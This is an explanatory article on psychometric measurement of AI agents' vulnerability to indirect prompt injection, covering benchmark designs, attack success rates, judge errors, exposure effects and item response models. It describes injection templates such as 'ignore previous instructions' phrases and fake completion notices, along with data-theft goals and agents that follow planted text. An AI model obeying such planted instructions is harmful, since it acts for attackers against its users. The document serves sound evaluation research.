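# Psychometric methods for measuring how susceptible AI agents are to attack

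## How agent vulnerability benchmarks work

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can read and send email, edit files, control a browser or move money, usually for a user who does not watch every step. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write text meant to steer it. Since 2024, researchers have published benchmarks that measure how often such attempts work. Their main metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Psychometrics, the discipline behind school examinations and psychological tests, addresses the closely related problem of turning right and wrong answers into a measurement that keeps its meaning when the questions change. Whether its methods apply to attacks on agents depends a good deal on how researchers build and score the benchmarks.

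### From a user's request to a scored attack

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It picks a tool and fills in the parameters, the surrounding software (the scaffold) runs the tool, and the result is added to the model's context, the text it uses to work out its next step. Developers generally trust the system prompt and the user's request but distrust tool results, yet the model receives them all in the same text. Separators mark where each source begins and ends, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat the sources differently. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this without contacting the agent directly, by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read while working for its user.

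In a task from one of the benchmarks below, a user asks an agent how many appointments there are on 15 May. In this invented, harmless attack, an outsider has sent the user a meeting invitation whose description includes a request to add an event called "Buy oat milk" to the calendar before answering. The agent calls the calendar tool and gets back three events, including the outsider's, so the planted request is now in its context along with the user's question. The agent may just count the three appointments and answer, or it may add the event first. Two small programs then inspect the outcome. One checks whether the answer has the right number, and the other compares the calendar before and after the run to see whether the event was added. If it was, the attack counts as a success, even if the user got a correct answer and noticed nothing.

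### Five benchmarks

*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) has the simplest design. It crosses 17 user cases with 62 attacker cases, all written with help from GPT-4, to produce 1,054 test cases. Each test runs without a live environment. It assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, supplies the poisoned result and records what the agent does next. For the 30 attacker cases that harm the user directly, such as by unlocking the front door, the attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool once. For the 32 that steal data, the agent must retrieve the data and then send it on, with GPT-4 simulating the first tool's reply. Every case is run with the attacker's instruction alone and again with a fixed phrase before it that tells the agent to ignore everything earlier. Adding the phrase raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 23.6% to 47.0% but lowered it on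 Claude-2 from 11.4% to 3.4%.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single simulated step with four working mock applications: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They contain 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, the paper's name for attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal within each application, 40 by 6 in the workspace for instance, gives 629 security cases. After each run, fixed functions check the state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three figures: the share of user tasks solved with no attack present, the share of cases in which the agent solves the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the ASR. Researchers can run the same 629 cases with any attack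 wording by supplying a function that turns any goal into text.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests ten agents in ten scenarios, from finance to autonomous driving, with 50 agent tasks and 400 attack tools. Besides indirect injection, its attacks include malicious user prompts, poisoned memory and a backdoor in the system prompt. Five templates present the attacker's instruction on its own, after a special character such as a line break, after an order to ignore previous instructions, after a fake notice that the task is complete, or after all three combined. An attack succeeds when the agent uses the attacker's tool. Across 13 models, indirect injection succeeded 27.55% of the time on average, and a mixture of attack types succeeded 84.30% of the time.

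The b3 benchmark, from *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), returns to single steps, this time to compare the underlying models without the rest of the agent. Its unit is the "threat snapshot", which consists of the full context a model would receive at one moment of an agent's work, a slot for the attack, and a rule that scores the reply between 0 and 1. The benchmark covers ten agents at three defence levels: a light system prompt, a stricter prompt with more harmless material around the attack, and the light prompt with the same model added as a judge. To collect attacks, the study had some 947 recruits play a hacking game. They produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 worked. Bazinska and colleagues replayed the successful attacks against seven models and kept the seven strongest for each agent and level, 210 in all.

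The benchmark then runs each model against every agent's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, which produces 3,150 scored replies. The model's vulnerability score is the average of those scores. Its 95% interval comes from a bootstrap, which recomputes the average many times on random redraws of the recorded results. The redraws keep the attacks and snapshots fixed, so the interval covers randomness in the model's replies but not in the selection of the final 210 attacks. Bazinska and colleagues checked the effect of attack selection separately and found that the ranking of models held up under other selections, with the quality of the attacks mattering most.

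*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave each model a sealed container and one shell command per turn, which is closer to how coding agents work today than a set of calendar and banking tools. It paired 40 long tasks, such as debugging and deployment, with 56 attacks, and ran an attack only where a task offered a suitable place to plant it. This produced 26,220 undefended runs across 19 models. Programs checked each run for hard evidence, such as a changed credential file, and a language model read the whole record and judged whether the injection influenced the agent's actions. The average attack success rate was 15.4% according to the programs and 19.6% according to the language model.

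The models tested in the 2024 papers are outdated, and so are the attack success rates reported for them. AgentDojo is still used, mostly as a test bed for other questions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs of 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites to see whether security comparisons stay stable when test conditions change. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses it to study machine-written attacks and reports that it now has over 900 task pairings. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside the newer AgentDyn to test guard models that screen tool calls. In the INFUSE paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe InjecAgent and ASB as predecessors and fault them for single simulated steps and scripted scaffolds. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks still rely on hand-written templates, as the early designs did, although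 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed generate the text by automated search.

### Items and the response matrix

Psychometricians call a single scored question an item. In an agent benchmark, an item is one scored test case with four parts: the user task, the attacker's goal, the template (the reusable wording that wraps the goal) and the attack's location. Six invented items, based on the calendar example, show how these parts can vary separately.

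| Item | User task | Attacker's goal | Template | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count appointments | Add "Buy oat milk" | Plain request | Event description |
| 2 | Count appointments | Add "Buy oat milk" | "Urgent" notice | Event description |
| 3 | Count appointments | Add "Buy oat milk" | "Urgent" notice | Event title |
| 4 | Count appointments | Email "hello" to the organiser | Plain request | Event description |
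| 5 | Count appointments | Email "hello" to the organiser | "Urgent" notice | Event description |
| 6 | Find a free hour | Add "Buy oat milk" | Plain request | Event description |

Items 1 and 2 differ only in template, items 2 and 3 only in placement, items 1 and 4 only in goal, and items 1 and 6 only in user task. If an agent repeatedly resists one item in a pair but not the other, the part that differs is the likely cause. Only some benchmarks allow this comparison. AgentDojo does because its templates are plug-ins. InjecAgent does for tasks, goals and its two wordings, but the placement depends on the user case. In INFUSE, each attack has its own wording and insertion rule, so goal and template can't be varied separately. The b3 attacks are whole texts written by individual players and can't be cleanly separated into parts.

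Running several agents on the same items produces a response matrix, with one row per agent and one column per item. In this example, which is also invented, 1 means the agent withstood the attack and 0 means the attacker reached the goal.

| Agent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
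| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 83% |

Most benchmark tables print only the last column. B and C have the same score there, even though only urgent notices worked on B and only plain requests worked on C. A test with a few more urgent items would have put C ahead. Real matrices also have missing entries. Nguyen and colleagues collected 1,977 undefended runs for Gemma-3-12B and 94 for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, so the averages in their table compare models that were not all given the same test.

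### What the scores are supposed to measure

An agent benchmark measures the whole system that produces the actions, meaning the model, its scaffold and any active safeguards, so a score reported under the model's name can mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 2026, reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.26% for that model on a set of coding scenarios. But a classifier for cyber-related content had rerouted most of the traffic, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

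Testers usually want to measure a latent trait, such as a pupil's arithmetic ability, which they can't observe directly and have to infer from the test taker's answers. For agents, the trait is resistance to attack, the opposite of susceptibility. Agents B and C above are a reason to doubt the assumption that resistance is a single quantity.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between agents. The rest is noise from rerunning the test, the choice of items, or other chance factors. If a second run with fresh attacks reshuffles the ranking, reliability is low and small score gaps between agents mean little.

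A score is valid if it supports the interpretation people give it, which is a separate question from whether it is reliable. The benchmarks contain several cases where a low attack success rate (ASR) does not show that an agent is hard to attack. In ASB, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR of the 13 models, 19.01%, but it also completed none of its tasks when it was not under attack. An agent that cannot use its tools cannot use them for an attacker either. It would probably get the same low ASR on every rerun, so the score could be highly reliable without measuring resistance. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a combined measure, Net Resilient Performance, which multiplies the share of tasks completed without attack by one minus the ASR and gives Mixtral a zero. In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged rate, 3.2%, but its runs kept hitting a cost cap, and Nguyen and colleagues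 warn that the figure "should not be read as robustness". Zhan and colleagues encountered the problem while writing test items. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted lacked details the tool needed, so an agent would have appeared to resist simply by asking for them. The team rewrote those instructions by hand.

### Who relies on the scores, and four problems

Developers use these figures to compare one version of a model with the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. Bazinska and colleagues designed b3 to help companies that build agents on another developer's model choose which one to use. Public bodies are interested too. Two of the researchers who built b3 work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the benchmark runs in the institute's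 own evaluation framework. A regulator that wanted to set a required level of security would need figures that are comparable across developers.

The browser test in the Fable 5.1 card gives a typical current figure. Anthropic placed attacks in 110 web environments and made ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.64%. With the strongest safeguards, none succeeded. Four problems limit what a reader can conclude from such numbers.

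The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack template and, more generally, on the attacker's skill. When Debenedetti and colleagues addressed the user by the wrong name in an otherwise unchanged attack on GPT-4o, the ASR fell from 45.8% to 23.2%. On the 40 coding scenarios in Anthropic's card, a better-trained automated attacker raised the ASR from 2.68% to 90.93% for Claude Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1, reversing which model looked safer.

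Scores also bunch at the extremes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. A test that every agent passes cannot rank the agents or show how much stronger an attack would have to be to succeed.

Publishing attacks also risks contamination, because developers can then train against them, on purpose or by accident. A falling ASR may then reflect familiarity with the test rather than resistance to attack. Partly for this reason, Bazinska and colleagues kept their strongest attacks out of the public release. Outsiders therefore work with much weaker material. The average attack in the open set scores 0.18 across models, compared with 0.56 for the best 210.

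The last problem is that scores are hard to compare across versions of the models and the tests. The earlier Opus 5 result used 129 browser scenarios, while the September card used 110. Comparing companies is even harder, because each runs its own scenarios and may count successes differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI measured an average ASR of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own indirect injection tests in August 2026. That is about one percentage point above Anthropic's 2.64% for Fable 5.1, but the gap could come from the tests as easily as from the models.

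## When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when a difference between two ASRs, such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1, is evidence about the systems themselves. They write about jailbreaking, which is wording a harmful request so that a chat model complies, and all their experiments use chat models. Most of the argument also applies to agents, which add some difficulties.

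### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of α, the probability that an attack succeeds. Three choices determine the value of α. The success criterion defines which outcomes count as successes, as an ideal expert would judge them. The goal distribution covers the range of goals attackers have, and the benchmark's goals should be a fair sample of it. The conditions cover the rest of the attack, such as what the attacker knows, whether the attacker can tune the attack on the target, and how many tries the attacker gets.

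A comparison of two ASRs is sound if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and each ASR measures its own quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. As an example of incoherence, they imagine a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Enrolling more patients would narrow the error bars but would not make the comparison useful. Similarly, narrow confidence intervals around two ASRs do not make the ASRs worth comparing.

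Attack goals are easy to choose badly. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political category, they found one that a model clearly could not answer without breaking OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. A model that answers harmless requests gets a high ASR without doing anything wrong. The same would happen to an agent if the planted instruction asked for something the user might well have wanted.

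Conditions can differ even when two models are tested on the same benchmark. The b3 benchmark's final set contains the attacks that worked best on seven particular models. A model released later faces attacks that were chosen because they worked on other models, and it could score lower for that reason alone.

### One try or many

The paper's main case is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of these for the final verdict.

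If each of K independent tries succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, this is about 98%, so a request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 would almost always be counted as a successful attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0, which makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The published comparison had reported 88% on this model for the best of 17 jailbreaks, counting the best of about 50 tries per request, and 31% for the plain requests with one try each. The 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges, and few people run a chat model at temperature 2.0. But repetition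 also had a large effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses from the same model to each of 50 unaltered requests at that temperature. By their strictest judge's scoring, 50% of the requests had at least one success, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

A one-try average is not enough to calculate the best-of-K ASR. Suppose two hypothetical agents each have a one-try ASR of 1%. Every attack on the first agent works 1% of the time. On the second, one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. With 392 tries per attack, the first agent's ASR rises to about 98% and the second's stays at 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied the sampling settings. As the temperature rose, more requests had a small chance of success and the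 best-of-49 ASR climbed, while the one-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures.

The browser test of Fable 5.1 included ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. Those successes could have come from as few as 3 environments, if nearly every attempt in them worked, or as many as 29, if each came from a different one. The share of environments with at least one success could therefore be anywhere from 2.7% to 26.4%.

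The one-try rate suits an attacker who gets one chance to plant a message, while an attacker who can keep sending messages faces something closer to the best-of-K rate. Problems arise when a comparison mixes the two. In one test by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, a jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25 responses, while a fictional-scenario jailbreak had a 32% success rate with one. When both got at most five responses, the fictional scenario had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

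### Errors by the judge

The ideal expert in the success criterion doesn't exist. A judge, meaning the rule or model that decides whether an attack worked, takes the expert's place and makes mistakes. Suppose a share α of attacks really succeed. The judge correctly flags some fraction of these, its true positive rate (TPR). Of the remaining 1 − α, it wrongly flags another fraction, its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two groups gives the ASR that the benchmark will report on average:

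E[ASR] = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

In an invented example, two agents each face 1,000 attacks, and 20 succeed against each. The judge detects 18 of the 20 in both cases. Agent A declines the other 980 in a few words, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of these replies, about 10. Agent B tends to quote the planted instruction while explaining why it won't follow it, and the judge mistakes 5% of its refusals for compliance, which adds 49. False alarms can easily outnumber real successes when successes are this rare. A's measured ASR is 2.8% and B's is 6.7%, although the agents are equally vulnerable.

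Two ASRs may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each system and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Most of its errors on the first system are successful attacks it misses, while most on the second are failed attacks it counts as successes.

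Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, found this happening with real judges. They ran eight judges on identical outputs from two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, under GCG attacks. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found nearly equal ASRs of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which would make Llama-3 look about twice as vulnerable. Of the 40 Llama-3 responses it flagged, 34 were not successes according to the hand labels, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark reversed the order, at 4.4% and 1.9%, because it missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 labelled successes, most of them fake news or fake reviews. The HarmBench gap is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests,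 and the other six judges put the models within one percentage point of each other.

The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* compares this unequal error to differential item functioning, where a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true success rate: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). In the invented example, this recovers the true rate of 2% for both agents. The correction requires separate error rates for each agent, which means hand-labelling a sample of each agent's runs. When successes are rare, it is also sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the labelled sample put B's false positive rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be 3.1%, about one and a half times the true rate.

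Few tools come with such checks. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, examined Garak, a popular open-source program that runs standard attacks on a language model and reports ASRs. They compared its built-in judges, mostly keyword rules, with a language model judge on the same responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Another language model, used as referee, agreed with the built-in judges 72% of the time in those 22 categories and with the language model judge 89% of the time. The referee agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses. Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge can move an ASR by up to 33 percentage points either way. This figure is better read as an upper limit, because their calculation allows for every error going in the same direction, and in practice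 some would cancel out.

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success rather than from errors. In the web-agent benchmark *ANGLER* (2026), agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker's objective was complete at the end in only 17.1%. Either figure could be reported as the ASR. Judges also seem to disagree less when the definition is strict. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 agent runs and counted almost the same share of full successes, 5.6% and 5.3%. When partial compliance also counted, the figures were 7.6% and 12.6%.

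### Attacks that never reach the agent

A chat model always receives the attack, but an agent may finish its task without opening the email that contains the attack, or break down before it gets that far. Most benchmarks record these runs as failed attacks, just like runs in which the agent read the instruction and ignored it. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore the share of runs in which the planted text reached the agent (the exposure rate) multiplied by the success rate among those runs.

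An agent's attack success rate (ASR) can change even if its resistance to attack does not. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted instructions in the output of the first, second or a later tool that GPT-4o-mini would call, in 20 scenarios. Moving the attack from the first tool to the second cut the ASR from 60% to 20%, but 13 of the 20 runs with the attack at the second tool ended before the agent got there. Among the runs that reached the planted instructions, the agent followed them in 12 of 18 at the first tool and 4 of 7 at the second, which is too small a sample to show any change in resistance.

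*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) reports a much larger test of 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, with injected text as one of four planted hazards. The text reached the agent in 56.0% of runs on average. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs, but in 19.5% of the runs in which they saw it. More capable models came across the hazards more often, so the rate over all runs understates susceptibility most for weak models.

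Adjusting for exposure can also change a ranking. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tried to lure web agents into uploading a user's session data to an attacker's site. Over 72 runs per model, the ASR was 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for GPT-5.4 and 61% for GPT-5.2. Among exposed runs only, the rates were 64%, 70% and 77%, which reverses the order. Neither set of figures is precise enough to settle the order (in the first, adjacent models differ by about one run), but the adjustment raised GPT-5.2's ASR by 16 points and left Claude Sonnet 4.5's unchanged.

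Dropping every unexposed run would also be a mistake, because some agents avoid exposure on purpose. In another of Malla and Siby's attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the page with the main payload, and in 92% of runs it had warned the user and turned back. A success rate computed only from exposed runs would therefore leave out the model that did best. Malla and Siby count a run as a successful defence if the agent stayed away and gave an explicit warning, and as inconclusive if it missed the attack without one. A benchmark that reports exposure, success among exposed runs and overall ASR lets readers tell these cases apart.

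Invalid outputs raise a similar problem. Some agents, especially those built on weak models, produce tool calls that the software can't read. In InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues therefore report an "ASR-valid", which leaves such outputs out of the denominator. If 40 of 100 outputs are unreadable and 12 attacks succeed, the ASR is 12% over all cases and 20% over valid ones. Zhan and colleagues found that more capable models generally produced a larger share of valid outputs, so the plain ASR makes weak models look more resistant to attack than they are, as it did with Mixtral-8x7B in ASB. Runs that crash for other reasons also lower the plain ASR if the benchmark scores them as failed attacks.

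### An audit of one agent benchmark

One benchmark can have several of these faults without anyone noticing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited the code and data of an unnamed indirect prompt injection benchmark. The benchmark's software planted an attack only if a free-text field in the test case matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of the 43 attack cases, the field didn't match, so the software never delivered the intended attack. It gave no error message and counted each of these runs as an attack trial.

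The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent used it for. Suppose a user asks an agent to check that some vendors are in a database, and a planted instruction asks it to pull their bank details from the same database. An agent that ignores the planted instruction and looks up the vendors has still used the database tool, so the benchmark would score it as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs under this rule and under one that also checked what the agent did with the tool. The ASR was 21.7% under the first rule and 1.2% under the second.

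A run with no attack is an easy way to catch this kind of fault, since any "success" must come from the scoring rule or the model's ordinary behaviour. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests language models on long documents, includes such a run. On one paper-review task, the outcome the attacker wanted occurred 3% of the time when no attack was planted.

The benchmark also used one small set of files and emails for all its tasks. Many harmless tasks failed because a file didn't exist but were counted as blocked by the defences, which made the agents look less capable than they were. The benchmark kept only the final percentages, with no record of individual runs, so nobody could check the results.

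Shaw rebuilt the test with all four faults fixed. The benchmark had reported an ASR of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but in the new version none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the model reached the planted text in 41 of them. How much each fault contributed to the drop is unknown, because the old runs no longer exist and can't be rescored. The result also doesn't show that the model is safe. The attacks were subtle and fixed in advance, and Shaw warns that cruder or better-adapted ones might work. With only 43 cases, a result of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Shaw reports security as "unmeasurable" for another model, which failed all ten simple tool-use tasks in a preliminary check. The audit covers a single benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

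### Comparisons under a fixed protocol

A company that runs the same scenarios with the same attacks, number of tries and judge on every release may avoid most of the problems outsiders face when they compare published figures. The quantities then match, but a constant bias in the judge can still change the size of the difference. If the TPR and FPR are the same for both versions, the judge-error formula gives a difference in expected ASR of (TPR − FPR)(α₁ − α₂). The measured difference is smaller than the real one but has the same sign, as long as the judge flags real successes more often than failures. Erez and colleagues found some support for assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. The uncertainty from their judges depended mainly on the type of attack and was much the same for all three models they tested.

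But a fixed judge's error rates can still change between versions of a model, because a new version may write differently. OpenAI's moderation classifier put the ASR at 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, the next generation from the same developer, while the ASR based on Wan and colleagues' hand labels hardly changed. To rule out a change in the judge's error rates, the developer would have to label a sample of runs from each new version by hand.

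Exposure can also change when the protocol stays the same. If a new version gets further into its tasks and encounters the planted text in 80% of runs instead of 50%, and both versions follow the text in 20% of those runs, the ASR rises from 10% to 16% with no change in how the agent responds to an attack. (These numbers are invented, but the direction fits what Lia and Roy Dipta found about capability.) Users of the new version do face more successful attacks, but a developer who mistook the increase for a loss of resistance might retrain the model when it would be better to filter what it reads.

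A fixed protocol also doesn't help compare companies that each use their own. If a company changes its protocol, as Anthropic did with its browser test, the ASRs from before and after the change may not estimate the same quantity.

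## Item response models of resistance to attack

A tester could compare two agents that faced different attacks if every attack's strength had been measured on one scale. Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and many solve it with item response theory (IRT). An IRT model estimates both the agents' resistance and the attacks' strength from a response matrix. The closest published applications are to chat-safety tests and coding agents.

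### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, has one number for each agent, its resistance θ, and one for each item, its difficulty b. The chance that the agent withstands the attack depends only on the gap between them:

P(resist) = σ(θ − b)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. An agent whose θ equals the attack's b withstands it half the time. The chance is 73% when θ is one unit above b, 88% when it is two units above, and 12% when it is two units below. The difficulty b therefore measures the attack's strength, as in the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook.

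Difficulty is a property of the whole item, so the same wording may have a different b in an event's title than in its description. Resistance is likewise a property of the whole agent, including its scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a study of coding agents, models θ as the sum of a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold. This makes it possible to predict results for untested pairings, provided that the model and the scaffold each appear elsewhere in the data.

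As an invented example, suppose a calibrated bank, meaning a pool of attacks with known difficulties, holds 100 weak attacks with b = −1 and 100 strong ones with b = 2. Agent E faces the weak attacks and withstands 80, while agent F faces the strong ones and withstands 40, so their attack success rates (ASRs) are 20% and 60%. An agent that withstands 80% of attacks is 1.39 units above their difficulty, which puts E at θ = 0.39. F is 0.41 units below the difficulty of the strong attacks, at θ = 1.59. F is therefore more resistant than E despite its higher ASR, and with 100 attacks each, the gap in θ is much larger than chance would explain.

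This works because the calibration put all 200 attacks on one scale before either agent was involved. It fails if an attack that is strong against E is weak against F. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reports a test of the idea on ordinary benchmark questions, using 50 hard and 50 easy subsets of 100 questions from each dataset. A language model's average score shifted with the difficulty of the subset, while the IRT estimate stayed accurate.

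When all agents face the same items, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as a simple count of the attacks each withstood, because θ then depends only on that count. Agents B and C in the earlier six-item example each withstood four attacks, so they would get the same θ despite their different weaknesses.

### Discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each item:

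P(resist) = σ(a(θ − b))

The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of resisting rises around the difficulty b. With a = 2, an agent one unit above an attack's difficulty resists it 88% of the time and an agent one unit below resists it 12% of the time, so the result is good evidence of which agent is which. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. An attack might have a low a because its success depends largely on something other than resistance, such as whether the agent happens to open the right email.

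Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted these models to the answers of up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. Item discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. They also tried adding a minimum chance of passing an item for even the weakest models and a maximum below 100% for even the strongest, but these extra parameters rarely improved the fit enough to justify them. For agents, a minimum might be more useful, since even a very susceptible agent passes if it never reads the attack.

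Under the 2PL, θ depends on the sum of the discriminations of the attacks withstood, so two agents that withstand the same number of attacks can get different estimates. However, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between 2PL estimates and plain safety scores on six chat-safety benchmarks. A developer who only wants to rank agents on one fixed set of attacks gains little from fitting the 2PL. The model helps more when agents face different attacks, or when running the full set costs too much.

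### Which attacks are worth running

An agent with θ = 1 faces three attacks in the invented example below.

| Attack | a | b | P(resist) | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| Matched | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Strong | 1 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.149 |

Fisher information measures how much one result narrows the estimate of θ. Under the 2PL it equals a²P(1 − P). The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P = 0.5, because a result that was almost certain in advance adds little. Information also grows with the square of a, so attacks that separate agents sharply are more informative. Information from different attacks adds up, and the standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total. Here the total is 1.254 and the standard error is about 0.89.

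Most of that comes from the matched attack. Alone, it gives a standard error of 1.00, while the other two together give 1.98. A tester would need 12 attacks like the matched one, or 106 like the weak one, to reduce the standard error to 0.3.

The most informative attack depends on the agent. For an agent at θ = 3, the matched attack's information falls to 0.07 and the strong attack's rises to 0.24. The tester doesn't know θ in advance, so adaptive tests choose each attack using the results so far. Information measures only how much an attack helps estimate θ, so a red team looking for a way into the first agent would still pick the strong attack, which succeeds 82% of the time.

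### Estimating the parameters

At the start, the tester knows neither the agents' resistance nor the attacks' parameters. The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, estimates the attacks first.

1. A reference set of agents runs the attacks, which fills in the response matrix.
2. The analyst assumes that the resistances of these agents follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
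3. For a trial set of a and b values, a program calculates how probable each agent's row of results would be at every possible θ. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to values of θ that are common under the normal distribution.
4. The program multiplies the averages for all the agents and adjusts a and b until the product is as large as possible.
5. With a and b now fixed, the analyst estimates θ for each agent, including new ones that played no part in the calibration.

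The assumption in step 2 also defines the scale. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the predicted probabilities stay the same if every θ and b shifts by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and a shrinks to match. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions. Here θ = 1 means one standard deviation above the average reference agent, which might itself be easy to attack. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that item parameters, too, are relative to the models tested. Takayama and Shimizu also multiply a by 1.702 in their formula, so their a = 1 gives a steeper curve than a = 1 does here.

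For step 5, both safety studies use the posterior mode, the most probable θ given the results and a prior belief about θ. With the standard normal distribution as the prior, it is the value that solves

θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ)

where xⱼ is 1 if the agent withstood attack j and 0 if it didn't, and Pⱼ is its chance of withstanding the attack at that θ. Each attack contributes the difference between the actual and the expected result, weighted by its discrimination.

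Suppose an agent withstands the weak and matched attacks from the table but not the strong one. At θ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.12 + 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.94, so the solution is slightly lower, at 0.97. The prior adds 1 to the information, which lowers the standard error from 0.89 to 0.67. It also has a large effect on the estimate, which would be 1.88 without it. If the agent had withstood all three attacks, the results alone would give no finite estimate, while the posterior mode would be 1.43. The prior matters much less after a hundred informative attacks.

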